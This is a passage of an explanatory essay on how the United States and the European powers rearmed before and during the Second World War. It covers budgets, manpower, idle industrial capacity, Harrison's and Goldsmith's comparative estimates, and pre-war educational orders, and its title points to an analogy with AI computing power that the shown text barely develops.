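# How the United States turned idle industry into arms production in the Second World War, and the analogy with AI computing power

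## The United States in the 1930s: a small military and idle factories

Between roughly 1938 and 1945, the United States redirected its economy, the world's largest, from civilian goods to weapons. Defence spending rose from 1.7 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) in the fiscal year ending June 1940 to 37.9 per cent in the year ending June 1944. Over the same four years, the armed forces grew from under half a million people to more than eleven million, and American factories came to make more munitions (weapons and combat equipment, including ships, aircraft and shells) than those of any other country.

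American politicians still invoke the wartime mobilization, under President Franklin Roosevelt's phrase "the arsenal of democracy", when they want more weapons. People who think about artificial intelligence cite it as evidence of how fast a country could redirect or expand its computing hardware in an emergency. Both arguments depend on the country's starting conditions. The United States began with an odd combination of a weak army and enormous industrial capacity, a good part of it idle.

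### Four terms

Latent capacity is an economy's ability to make more arms by using plants, workers, skills and materials that are now idle or serving civilians. A busy typewriter factory, for example, makes no weapons, but its machines and fitters could make machine guns. The War Department was studying this possibility in the late 1930s, according to Watson's *Prewar Sentiment and Its Effect on the Army*, a chapter of the Army's official history of the war.

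Slack is the idle part of latent capacity, which a government can use without cutting civilian output. A steel furnace shut down for lack of orders is slack, and so is its laid-off crew. A busy typewriter factory is not, because converting it to arms production would leave civilians with fewer typewriters.

Conversion is this switch of an existing civilian plant or firm to war products, as distinct from building a new plant. Mobilisation is the whole process of redirecting an economy to war. In the United States it included drafting men, ordering rifles for them, paying for a factory to make the rifles and deciding which steel the factory would get. A country can mobilise mostly by building new plants, with little conversion, and it can convert plants when it has no slack. Arguments about the 1940s often go wrong because they treat the four terms as interchangeable.

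### Money and men, 1919 to 1939

The yearly figures below come from two Census Bureau compilations, *National Defense and Veterans* (2003) for spending and *Armed Forces and Veterans* (1975) for military personnel. Spending is the combined outlay of the Army and Navy departments for the fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. Personnel figures are as of that date.

| Year | Army and Navy outlays ($ billion) | Share of federal outlays (%) | Army (thousands) | Navy (thousands) |
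|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 11.0 | 59.5 | 852 | 272 |
| 1920 | 2.4 | 37.1 | 204 | 122 |
| 1921 | 1.8 | 34.9 | 231 | 133 |
| 1922 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 149 | 100 |
| 1923 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 133 | 94 |
| 1924 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 143 | 98 |
| 1925 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 137 | 95 |
| 1926 | 0.7 | 23.1 | 135 | 93 |
| 1927 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 135 | 95 |
| 1928 | 0.7 | 24.7 | 136 | 96 |
| 1929 | 0.8 | 25.3 | 139 | 97 |
| 1930 | 0.8 | 25.3 | 139 | 97 |
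| 1931 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 141 | 93 |
| 1932 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 135 | 93 |
| 1933 | 0.8 | 17.0 | 137 | 91 |
| 1934 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 138 | 92 |
| 1935 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 139 | 95 |
| 1936 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 168 | 106 |
| 1937 | 1.2 | 15.3 | 180 | 114 |
| 1938 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 185 | 119 |
| 1939 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 190 | 125 |

The money column probably overstates military spending a little, because the War Department also paid for rivers, harbours and the Panama Canal. According to one breakdown that Watson reproduces, such work took nearly 30 per cent of the department's 1939 appropriation.

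Nearly all of the military's shrinkage after the First World War was over by 1923, before the Depression began. The Army went from 2.4 million men in June 1918 to 133,000 five years later, and outlays fell from $11 billion to $0.7 billion. Congress had planned for a larger Army. The National Defense Act of 1920 allowed for 280,000 enlisted men, but *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* (Devine, 2025) recounts that Congress cut the authorised strength to 137,000 the next year. Time's *Waning Strength* gave the count for June 1926 as 131,707 officers and men, against the 297,726 that the act provided for. Every June from 1923 to 1935, the Army counted between 133,000 and 143,000 people.

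The budget squeeze of the early 1930s barely changed the number of troops. Military spending also held up fairly well, at $0.8 billion a year until 1933 and $0.7 billion in 1934, while falling prices made each dollar go further. The military's share of federal outlays fell from 25 per cent in 1930 to under 11 per cent in 1934, mainly because the rest of the budget roughly doubled as Washington spent on relief. The Army made its cuts in new weapons and equipment, because pay, clothing and food for a fixed number of men were almost impossible to reduce. According to Watson, new equipment took 9.6 per cent of the Army's military funds in 1932, 6.2 per cent in 1933 and 3.2 per cent in 1934, before recovering to 15.3 per cent in 1936.

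This happened just as the stock of weapons left over from 1918, which Congress had insisted on using up first, was wearing out. General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff from 1930 to 1935, judged that by 1930 important classes of these weapons were used up or close to "mechanical exhaustion", as quoted in Time's *MacArthur's Turn*. In his annual report for 1933, summarised in the wire story *Increase Advocated*, he complained that the country had built only twelve tanks since the war and asked Congress to reverse a 15 per cent pay cut.

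The US Army had about 125,000 enlisted soldiers in June 1935. In a letter of June 1940, General George Marshall, then chief of staff, told a congressman that the Army's strength had been "cut and cut" until it reached 118,750 in 1935. *Military*, a reference entry on the Depression-era Army, leaves the same impression. Watson points out that 118,750 was a budget figure that excluded the Philippine Scouts, a force of Filipino soldiers within the US Army. The General Staff had already used the same number in its 1929 survey.

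The familiar picture of a neglected military fits the ground army well but the Navy much less. In June 1933 Roosevelt set aside $238 million for new warships from public-works money meant to create jobs. The Army's arsenals got $2.5 million from the same recovery programme in July. Pacifist groups denounced even that as corrupting the poor who lived on relief, and in the next appropriation Congress banned the use of relief funds to make munitions, a ban that lasted until 1937. Between 1933 and 1939 the Navy grew from 91,000 people to 125,000, and combined Army and Navy spending doubled from its 1934 low.

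The Army grew after 1935, once Congress paid for 46,250 more men, but its equipment was still old. Of the $454 million that Congress gave it for military purposes in fiscal 1939, 59 per cent went on pay and subsistence, $84 million on new equipment and $5 million on research. A single new battleship cost twenty times that research budget. In September 1939 Marshall estimated that the Army was short of $700 million worth of materiel, much of which would take eighteen months to produce once funded. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study of munitions supply for a Washington defence institute, reports that the Army had just under 12,000 500-pound bombs and about 4,300 1,000-pound bombs when Germany attacked in the west in May 1940. Marshall wrote in his *Biennial Reports* that years of cuts had left the Army virtually that of a "third-rate power".

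### "Seventeenth in the world"

Almost every popular history of the period says that the US Army ranked seventeenth in the world, or eighteenth, or nineteenth, usually just behind a small European country. The number seventeen comes from MacArthur, who gave it to the House Appropriations Committee on 12 January 1933 and used it again in the annual report for that year. *Armies of the World* (1933), a wire report of the testimony in the *Star*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, gives some of the numbers behind the ranking. The United States had 132,069 men on active service and 307,120 in reserve. The British Empire, in eleventh place, had 403,182 and 711,453, and Italy, in third, had 457,189 and just over six million.

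The ranking must therefore have counted reserves. Britain's active army was nearly nine tenths the size of Italy's but ranked eight places lower, which makes little sense unless the ranking included Italy's six million reservists. Countries that conscripted young men for a year or two built up huge pools of former soldiers, which a small volunteer army did not produce, whatever its quality.

MacArthur's ranking counts trained or enrolled men on land. It leaves out the Navy, which by treaty was entitled to as many battleships as Britain's, and it doesn't measure what a country's factories could make. It dates from 1933, when the Army had 137,000 people, but later writers often move it to 1939, when the Army had 190,000. Versions that rank the Army eighteenth or nineteenth, usually in 1939 or 1940, don't trace back to a published count in the same way and are best treated as loose repetition.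 MacArthur gave his ranking while arguing for a bigger budget. That doesn't make it false, and the Army really was tiny.

### Idle plant and idle workers

The economy had also never fully recovered from the crash of 1929. Two estimates of unemployment in 1939 are in common use. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whose series became the official one, put it at 17.2 per cent of the labour force, while Michael Darby, in a 1976 paper, put it at 11.3 per cent. The estimates differ almost entirely because of how they classify some three million people on federal work relief, such as those the Works Progress Administration hired to build roads and schools. Lebergott followed the practice of the time and counted them as unemployed, whereas Darby counted them as employed because they had jobs and wages.

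Darby's figure may be the fairer measure of hardship, but Lebergott's looks closer as a measure of slack, because a man on a relief road gang could leave for an arms plant with only the road work lost. Both figures are high compared with 1929, when Lebergott puts unemployment at about 3 per cent. Neither measures how many of the unemployed would have been useful to an arms maker, since both count a dismissed machinist the same as a farmhand who had never seen a lathe.

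Industry also had idle capacity. Steel mills ran at about 40 per cent of their rated capacity in 1938, a year of sharp recession, and at about 65 per cent in 1939. American factories made almost 4.5 million passenger cars in 1929, 1.1 million in 1932, 2.0 million in 1938 and 2.9 million in 1939. The 1929 figure is roughly the least the industry could build at that time, but its capacity may have been lower by 1939 because some firms had failed and some plants had closed.

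Even with factories idle, the United States was by far the largest manufacturer in the world. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated its share of world manufacturing output at about 31 per cent in 1938, compared with about 13 per cent for Germany and 11 per cent for Britain. The American share had been about 39 per cent in 1928. Part of the decline came from growth elsewhere, above all in the Soviet Union, but a good part came from idle capacity.

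The United States had little arms industry in the 1930s. Hacker describes how firms left the munitions business after 1918, when orders dried up and the public accused them of profiteering, while the government's own arsenals were far too small to supply a major war. The country's reserve was its commercial industry, which in Hacker's view left it unprepared in the short run but ripe for mobilisation. That seems right, since an idle furnace could make steel for tanks within weeks, but there were no idle tank factories to use it, though how much of the later war effort came from idle capacity is disputed.

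### Why Congress and the public held back

Many Americans in the 1930s believed that bankers and arms makers had drawn the country into the First World War. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, investigated the munitions industry from 1934 to 1936. It found large wartime profits and bribery in foreign arms sales. It found no proof that the companies had caused the United States to enter the war in 1917, but the hearings strengthened the suspicion that they had.

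Congress then passed several neutrality laws. The 1935 act required the president to stop arms exports to all sides once a war broke out between foreign states. A 1936 act added a ban on loans to countries at war, and a 1937 act extended the rules to civil wars. Congress wanted to keep trade and credit from pulling the United States into a war again. As a side effect, the laws discouraged the kind of foreign orders that had built up American arms plants before 1917.

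The same mood affected small decisions too. The Army asked several times for $2 million a year for trial orders that would teach civilian firms to make weapons, but the bills failed until 1938. Watson blames pacifist writing that accused munitions makers of instigating war, and adds that companies became reluctant to take the work. Devine, drawing on the historian Russell Weigley, also points to MacArthur's use of regular troops in 1932 against the Bonus Marchers, veterans who had come to Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. Early in 1940, with Europe already at war, Congress cut an Army request for 166 aircraft to 57 and refused any four-engined bombers, which one opponent called "aggressive" weapons.

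Voters may not have supported low military spending. George Gallup, the pollster, claimed in 1947 that a 1935 poll had found strong support for spending more on the Army and Navy while Congress was cutting, and that the public was generally ahead of its representatives. Watson doubts that this sentiment had any force. Newspapers of the time carried almost no protest against the cuts, and congressmen who voted for them did not lose their seats over it. Gallup and Watson could both be right, since people may tell a pollster that they favour a bigger army without caring enough to vote anyone out over it.

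Budget rules also kept the military from making its full case to Congress, because officers could not lawfully ask for more than the president's budget contained. Marshall testified in 1941 that in spring 1939 he had wanted about $150 million for ammunition but had not asked the committee for it. Watson suspects that, after nearly two decades of refusals, Army chiefs had come to ask only for what they thought they could get.

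### Chronology, 1938 to 1945

Mobilisation began before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the naval expansion of the late 1930s and then to French and British war orders, and finds that American forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944. The spending and manpower figures below are again the Census Bureau's, for fiscal years ending on 30 June. Its GDP shares begin in 1940.

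| Year | Events | Defence outlays ($ billion; share of GDP) | People in uniform, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | May: Congress authorises a navy one fifth larger. September: Britain and France give way to Germany over Czechoslovakia at Munich. Autumn: Roosevelt presses for many more military aircraft. | 1.2 | 323,000 |
| 1939 | September: Germany invades Poland; Britain and France declare war. November: Congress lets countries at war buy American arms if they pay cash and carry them away in their own ships. | 1.4 | 334,000 |
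| 1940 | May to June: Germany conquers the Low Countries and France; Congress begins voting large sums. August: the government sets up the Defense Plant Corporation to pay for and own war plants that private firms run. September: first peacetime draft. | 1.7 (1.7%) | 458,000 |
| 1941 | March: the Lend-Lease Act lets the president supply allies without cash payment. December: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; the United States enters the war. | 6.4 (5.6%) | 1.8 million |
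| 1942 | January: the War Production Board takes charge of war output and restricts civilian production. February: the last civilian cars leave the lines. November: the board announces the Controlled Materials Plan, which divides steel, copper and aluminium by quantity among the war programmes. | 25.7 (17.8%) | 3.9 million |
| 1943 | July: the Controlled Materials Plan takes full effect. Late in the year: munitions output peaks. | 66.7 (37.1%) | 9.0 million |
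| 1944 | June: Allied armies land in Normandy. | 79.1 (37.9%) | 11.5 million |
| 1945 | May: Germany surrenders. September: Japan signs its surrender. | 83.0 (37.5%) | 12.1 million |

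## How Germany, Britain, France and the Soviet Union rearmed

While Congress was still cutting the US Army's requests for aircraft, the European powers were years into rearmament, the peacetime build-up of forces and arms production. They started at different times and ran into different limits. These differences help us judge how much of the later American lead came from effort and how much from starting conditions.

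In *Resource mobilization for World War II*, Harrison (1988) compared the American, British, Soviet and German war efforts. For weapons he used estimates published in 1946 by Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of economics and planning at the US War Production Board. Goldsmith valued every country's combat munitions at 1944 American prices, so differences in national price levels do not affect the comparison.

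| Combat munitions, $ billion a year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–9 (average) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1942 | 20 | 9 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1943 | 38 | 11 | 14 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

According to Goldsmith, Germany made eight times as many munitions as the United States in the late 1930s, and as many as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. By 1943 the United States made nearly three times as many as Germany. These figures are estimates, especially the Soviet ones, and they leave out France. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, instead counted each power's tanks, guns, aircraft and ships, but *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2013) objects that this count omits ammunition, a large part of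 all arms output.

### Germany

Hitler came to power in January 1933 having promised the generals that he would rearm at top speed, and measured by spending, he did. Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, puts German military spending at 11 per cent of national income by 1936. Harrison puts it at 17 per cent in 1938, the last full year of peace, and 25 per cent in 1939.

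Much of Germany's rearmament drew on idle workers and factories. The Depression had left mass unemployment, and the rate did not fall below 4 per cent until 1938. Between 1932 and 1938 national output grew by almost three times as much as military spending, so the government could arm without first taking workers and plant away from other uses. It still restrained consumption, under the slogan "guns before butter", so households gained less from the recovery than they might have.

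The tighter limit was foreign exchange. German industry depended on imported raw materials, which Germany had to pay for with exports. The Four-Year Plan of 1936 tried to replace imports with rubber, oil and textiles made synthetically at home. Even so, Germany had to export steel that the armed forces wanted for ships, tanks and aircraft. Maiolo argues that German rearmament had reached a plateau by the end of 1937. Spending as a share of income kept rising after that, so the plateau must have been in the growth of the forces, not in the budget. After the Munich crisis of September 1938, Hitler ordered a fivefold expansion of the air force and a huge battle fleet. By the summer of 1939 those plans had failed.

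### Britain

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the government's defence planners to renew this "ten-year rule" daily, so that a great war was always assumed to be at least ten years away. The cabinet dropped the rule in early 1932, after Japanese expansion in Asia, but added that this did not justify raising military spending without regard to the country's finances.

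Britain began serious rearmament in 1935. Defence spending rose from £113.9 million (2.8 per cent of GDP) in the financial year 1934–35 to £262 million (5.5 per cent) in 1937–38 and £382.5 million (7.7 per cent) in 1938–39, according to Duncan Weldon's essay *The fourth arm of defence* in Engelsberg Ideas. This was the largest peacetime increase in British history, but Britain's defence burden was still less than half of Germany's.

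Harrison argues that Britain did not spend more on arms, despite widespread unemployment, because officials feared financial instability more than attack. Until March 1938 the government held that defence orders must not interfere with normal trade. Until March 1939 it also planned for a war of "limited liability", in which Britain would not need a large army on the continent. Weldon is more sympathetic to the Treasury, which in his account worried less about the cost of borrowing than about whether the country had enough workers and factories to fill the orders without overheating the economy. The Treasury saw financial credit and industrial strength as the "fourth arm of defence", alongside the three services, and believed that Britain would lose the long war it expected if it exhausted them early.

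The two accounts may fit different years. The government funded the first increases, up to 1935, from a smaller budget surplus without new borrowing, which looks like financial caution. The Treasury later accepted a defence loan, and after that the shortage of suitable capacity is the better explanation. The total number of unemployed, though in the millions, is little guide to how many toolmakers an aircraft factory could hire, and the same doubt applies to the American figures for 1939.

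From 1938 Britain put military needs ahead of economic concerns. Its aircraft output in the first half of 1939 was nearly four times that of a year earlier. At the time of the Munich crisis the Royal Air Force had 26 fighter squadrons for home defence, six of them with the most modern aircraft. A year later it had 39, of which 26 had modern aircraft.

Once the war began, Britain put its idle workers and factories to use and then cut other spending deeply. *Statistical Summary of the Period*, a set of tables in the British official history, shows war spending rising from 7 per cent of national income in 1938 to 52 per cent in 1941, while consumer goods and services fell from 79 to 58 per cent. By 1941 Britain was also running down its capital stock by 5 per cent of national income a year and drawing on overseas wealth and credit for another 12 per cent. Living standards fell by less than the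 consumption share suggests, because total output had grown by about a quarter.

### France

France had the smallest economy of the four countries, about half the size of Germany's in 1938 on Harrison's 1998 estimates. It had begun to rearm by 1936, in response to Germany's breaches of the peace settlement and Italy's war in Ethiopia. Harrison leaves France out of his tables of military burdens, and says only, in his 1988 article, that French preparations were as limited as British ones, both absolutely and relative to the economy. That would put the French burden in 1938 somewhere near Britain's 7 per cent. French output rose by about 7 per cent in 1939, so France probably still had some idle capacity when the war began.

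French planners wanted to convince the German generals that Germany could not win quickly. According to Maiolo, they planned to do this with the Maginot Line of frontier defences, elite armoured units and a large air force. The air force was the weak point. In 1936 and 1937 the Popular Front, a left-wing coalition government, nationalised the aircraft industry to expand it, but the reorganisation delayed production. During the Munich crisis France had about a dozen modern fighters. Output jumped in 1939 and 1940. The nationalisation may well have been a good investment, but it weakened France for about two years, including the time of Munich.

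French and British leaders also had a political objection to arming faster. It would have required a state-run war economy in peacetime, and they said repeatedly that this would mean giving up the liberal society they were arming to protect. When war came in 1939, some officials in London and Paris were almost relieved, because they could now introduce controls they had not felt able to justify before.

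### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union began rearming first. Its planners had concluded from the First World War that winning the next war would take the whole economy, and the five-year plans from 1928 put heavy industry first. *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s* (Davies and Harrison, 2000), which draws on archives opened after the Soviet collapse, dates rapid rearmament from 1931 and "intense mobilisation" from 1936. The government hid the first phase, publishing a military budget of 1.4 billion rubles for 1933 when the true figure was 4.3 billion.

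Soviet defence spending, at the prices actually paid, was 2.4 per cent of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) in 1928, 6.2 per cent in 1937 and 13.0 per cent in 1940. At 1937 prices, the 1940 share was 17.3 per cent, because weapons had become cheaper relative to other goods. The growing volume of arms therefore took less from civilians than the volume alone would suggest. The number of weapons that the armed forces bought each year rose more than twentyfold between 1930 and 1940. The regular forces grew from 562,000 people in 1931 to 4.2 million in 1940, partly by absorbing part-time territorial units.

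Unlike Germany in 1933, the Soviet Union had no pool of unemployed workers to draw on. By the late 1930s it had what Harrison calls overfull employment, with more demand for labour and materials than the economy could meet. Factories hoarded workers and supplies, but planners could not use this slack. Faster rearmament therefore had to take resources from civilian uses, above all household consumption. Davies and Harrison found the same trade-off in 1934 to 1936, when harvests and wages were good but the arms industry struggled.

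In 1935, after four years of arming at full speed, the number of weapons the Soviet Union procured fell by more than a quarter. Aircraft factories were introducing new types, and the artillery and ammunition plants were supposed to adopt stricter drawings that made parts interchangeable. Between January and October the aircraft industry delivered 859 of the 1,334 planes planned for those months. When the new drawings threatened current output, the head of the defence industry told at least one factory director to go back to the old ones. The industry lost most of a year to the change of models, but by 1936 production was growing quickly again and the new fighters were far better. The I-16 was about 60 per cent faster than the I-5 it replaced.

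The Soviet government also prepared for conversion in advance by placing defence orders with civilian factories all over the country. These factories became a reserve that could switch to war production at once. The Soviet Union had therefore planned part of its latent capacity, whereas nearly all of the latent capacity in the United States before 1940 was an accident of peacetime industry.

### Resources used and resources paid for

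Wartime burdens are harder to compare than peacetime ones because the Allies supplied each other. From March 1941 the United States sent weapons, food and materials to Britain, the Soviet Union and others under Lend-Lease. If an American tank went to a British regiment, both governments counted it in their own defence spending. Adding the official figures together therefore counts the tank twice, and comparing them credits both countries with the effort of making it.

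Harrison dealt with this by calculating two measures for each country. The first shows the resources that a country's own war effort used, wherever they came from. The second shows the resources that the country financed at home, whoever used them. Both are shares of net national product, which is national output after deducting the wear and tear of capital. For the United States, with military spending M, net exports X and net national product Y:

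- resources used = (M − X) / Y
- resources financed at home = M / Y

For the other three countries, with net imports N, the adjustment runs the other way:

- resources used = M / Y
- resources financed at home = (M − N) / Y

In 1943, for example, American military spending was 53 per cent of net national product and net exports were 6 per cent, so American forces used 47 per cent. British military spending was 57 per cent and net imports were 10 per cent, so Britain financed 47 per cent itself. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of resources used and the second is the share financed at home.

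| Military burden, % of national income (used / financed at home) | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no figure | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 13 / 14 | 36 / 40 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 54 |
| Britain | 7 / 2 | 16 / 8 | 48 / 31 | 55 / 41 | 54 / 43 | 57 / 47 | 56 / 47 |
| Soviet Union | no figure | no figure | 20 / 20 | no figure | 75 / 66 | 76 / 58 | 69 / 52 |
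| Germany | 17 / 18 | 25 / 24 | 44 / 36 | 56 / 44 | 69 / 52 | 76 / 60 | no figure |

Britain used a larger share of its income on the war than the United States did, but the United States financed a larger share. Historians had generally held that Britain was more fully mobilised, a belief Harrison attributes partly to a statistical error. An earlier study had measured British spending against net product and American spending against gross product, which is more than a fifth larger. Harrison's own American figures were shares of net product, which is why they are much higher than the 37.9 per cent of GDP that the Census Bureau gives for fiscal 1944. In his 1998 chapter he switched to gross product, and the American burden for 1943 and 1944 came down to 42 per cent. Germany's was 70 per cent in 1943, the Soviet Union's 61 and Britain's 55.

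Lend-Lease accounts for only part of the gap between the measures. Britain's gap was already wide in 1940, before Lend-Lease, because Britain was paying for imports by running down its foreign assets. Germany's gap came from what it took out of occupied Europe, and does not include the labour of the 7.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war it held by 1944. The second measure also assumes that every net import, whether wheat or tanks, eased the war budget by its full value, which seems reasonable for a country under blockade.

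Harrison also asked how far economic growth paid for the war. Between the outbreak of war and the peak, American output grew by about half, enough to cover two thirds of the increase in domestically financed war spending. Growth covered just over half of the increase in Britain and at most a third in Germany. Soviet output fell by more than two fifths between 1940 and 1942, as German armies overran the west of the country, so Soviet civilians bore both the lost output and the whole increase in war spending.

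### Speed, depth and the short war

General Georg Thomas, who ran procurement for the German high command, distinguished armament in breadth, meaning forces ready to fight now, from armament in depth, meaning the factories, materials and trained workers that can keep supplying them. A country with a fixed budget has to choose between the two, since steel that goes into a tank this year can't also go into a tank factory.

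Harrison found that Germany leaned towards breadth, buying particular weapons and stocks for the next campaign and putting many men in uniform. In 1940 it spent about as much on military pay as on munitions, while Britain spent four times as much on munitions as on pay and the Soviet Union more than three times as much. In 1942 Germany made $900 worth of munitions per member of its armed forces, and the United States made $5,400 worth. Some of that gap reflects the western allies' preference for bombers and warships, which cost a great deal per person. But the Soviet Union, which had no such ambitions at sea or in strategic bombing, still put more of its money into munitions than Germany did.

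Germany's opponents could not choose when or where the war would start, so they had reason to prepare for a long one. Together they were also much richer. In Harrison's 1998 estimates, the great powers that were fighting the Axis by 1942 had a combined GDP 2.4 times that of the Axis in 1938. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after France's defeat, and rose to 3.1 by 1944. But turning economic output into weapons takes years, so a country that armed early could win a short war against richer opponents, though its chances worsened the longer the war lasted.

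On this argument, Germany had to win before its enemies mobilised, and above all before American industry did. Harrison therefore divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941 or some time in 1942, surprise, generalship and fighting skill mattered most, and the Axis powers came close to winning. After that it became a war of attrition, and size decided the outcome.

Goldsmith's figures fit this account, but they show that Germany's advantage was already shrinking before the United States entered the war. From 1935 to 1940 Germany produced about $18 billion worth of munitions, compared with $13 billion for the Soviet Union, $6 billion for Britain and $3 billion for the United States. That stock was Germany's early advantage. But in 1941 alone, Britain and the Soviet Union together produced $15 billion worth to Germany's $6 billion, while American output was still smaller than Germany's.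 American production in 1942 ended what remained of the advantage.

The short-war argument explains Germany's predicament better than it explains Germany's plans. An older school of historians held that Hitler had chosen a "Blitzkrieg economy", lightly mobilised for a series of short campaigns, which kept civilian production high until defeat outside Moscow forced a change. In 1988 Harrison still described the German economy as full of untouched reserves. He withdrew the point ten years later, concluding that German civilians had given up a great deal early on and that any slack was in wasteful uses inside the arms industry. In *The Economics of the Second World War*, Broadberry and Harrison treat the idea of a "peacelike" German war economy as overturned, but find it puzzling that heavy spending produced so few weapons. Possible explanations include military meddling in production, poor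 coordination and a long learning period in the factories. Maiolo adds that Hitler had meant to fight a total war in the early 1940s and went to war in 1939 with his preparations unfinished.

### Did the western powers arm too late?

Britain and France are usually said to have rearmed too little and too late. Harrison broadly agrees, arguing that Germany's opponents could have deterred it only by rearming in peacetime on a far larger scale than Germany did, but that they rearmed on a smaller one. Maiolo disagrees, claiming that Britain and France armed early enough, and with enough resources, to win the arms race.

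Maiolo's best evidence is the balance of forces in May 1940, when Germany attacked in the west. France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had 151 divisions against Germany's 135, about 14,000 artillery pieces against 7,378, 4,204 tanks against 2,439, and 4,469 bombers and fighters against 3,578. French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. He attributes the defeat to a risky German plan and catastrophic French decisions rather than to a lack of weapons.

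These totals combine four armies that had hardly planned together, and they count old and new guns alike. Even allowing generously for both problems, it is hard to argue that France fell because it had too few arms. The claim about deterrence is harder for Maiolo to defend, as he recognizes. He argues that deterrence worked in 1938, when Hitler backed away from a general war, and failed a year later partly because western rearmament was succeeding. Hitler could see Germany's lead shrinking and decided to fight while he still had one. If so, more arms in 1939 might have brought the war forward. More arms in 1935, before Germany had any lead to lose, might have deterred Hitler, but British unemployment was high then and the public was hostile to rearmament.

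Goldsmith estimates that the Soviet Union made more munitions than Germany from 1941 to 1943, but that Germany made more in 1940 and 1944. Maiolo therefore overstates one detail when he writes that the Soviet Union made more in every year of the war.

### Germany's late surge

German munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944, under heavy bombing. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, claimed the credit, and for decades historians largely agreed. They pointed to his rationalisation measures, such as reducing the number of weapon types and requiring firms to share know-how, and to a change in contracts. Under the old cost-plus contracts, the state repaid a firm's costs and added a percentage, so a firm earned more by spending more. Under fixed prices, which the government made the general rule in May 1942, a firm could keep at least part of what it saved.

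In *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) examined the yearly audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. They point out that Speer's production index exaggerates his success, because its base is the first two months of 1942, when output was unusually low, and because it includes repaired equipment and weapons from factories in occupied countries. The audits showed that aircraft makers had worked under fixed prices since 1937, and that in 1938 the government had told them to concentrate on a few types. The main result was a programme to build the Ju 88 bomber, in which Junkers directed the other firms and shared its designs and methods with them. The group built some 14,000 of them.

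Labour productivity in these aircraft firms rose mostly before 1942, as workers learned the job. After that, output grew because the firms kept adding machines and people. Speer's reforms had at best a minor influence. Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German arms output, and Budraß and colleagues cautioned in 2005 that other branches might look different. Their 2009 article, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, again found continuous growth in aircraft production. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole armament industry. They found no break in 1942 either, and expansion was steady except in 1941.

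## Orders, new plants and machine tools before Pearl Harbor

American munitions output passed Germany's in 1942, the first full year the United States was at war. This was possible only because the work had started before the country entered the war. According to Hacker, the War Department had finished 57 per cent of its new plant construction by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Construction had begun in 1940, some of the orders dated from 1938, and the Army had been listing firms that might fill such orders since the 1920s.

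Cancian and colleagues divide American mobilisation into rearmament until Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, expansion until Pearl Harbor, and total mobilisation after that. Car makers kept selling cars to the public throughout the first two stages.

### Surveys and plans

Army planners between the wars were trying not to repeat the supply failures of 1917. The War Department had ordered 10,000 field guns of one standard type for the First World War, but only 143 reached the front, a count Devine takes from the historian Arthur Herman. The National Defense Act of 1920 therefore made the assistant secretary of war, a civilian, responsible for planning how industry would supply the next big army.

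The assistant secretary's Planning Branch began with the things that would be hardest to get, because they were complicated, slow to make or known to few firms. It wrote purchasing plans for about 1,200 items and divided the country into procurement districts. Officers in each district visited factories, listed their machines and workers, and asked managers to accept an "allocation", a promise to make a set quantity of an item within a certain time if an emergency came. By 1926 the department had collected more than 20,000 allocations, but they were not binding, and a busy vice-president could file one and forget about it.

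The War Department founded the Army Industrial College in 1924 to teach officers about production. Students there wrote papers on how a maker of adding machines could switch to making revolvers, a cash-register firm to bomb fuses and a lawn-mower firm to shrapnel. About 1,000 officers had attended by the time the United States entered the war.

The top-level documents in this work were the Industrial Mobilization Plans, which the Army and Navy issued in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. These fairly short plans proposed emergency agencies, price and material controls, and draft laws, and listed the raw materials that the country would have to import. Until 1939 the planners based them on "M-Day", a single date, presumably after war had broken out, on which the president would give one administrator sweeping control of the economy. Roosevelt appointed a board to review the plan in August 1939. The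 board criticised the proposed organisation but recommended putting the plan into effect. Roosevelt dissolved the board in November without putting the plan into effect.

### Educational orders

A survey could show that a factory had the right lathes, but not whether its staff could make a bomb fuse that would pass an Army inspection. The Army therefore wanted to place educational orders for the hardest items. These were trial orders, too small to supply many weapons but large enough for a firm to design the tooling, train foremen and find out what went wrong. Congress refused to fund them until 1938, although the Naval History and Heritage Command traces the power to place them to the 1920 act.

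Procurement officers estimated that about 85 per cent of the value of an educational order came back to the Army as weapons and manufacturing equipment, and that the other 15 per cent went on training the plant's staff. Nearly 300 companies benefited from the orders in the two years after Congress funded them. Winchester, the gunmaker, later judged that its order for the M1 Garand, the Army's new semi-automatic rifle, had saved it a year in expanding production.

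This programme was cheap but late. If Congress had agreed to it in the 1920s, by 1940 some of the firms would have forgotten what they had learned and some of the weapons would have been obsolete. But an order placed in 1935 would still have been useful.

### Warships and foreign aircraft

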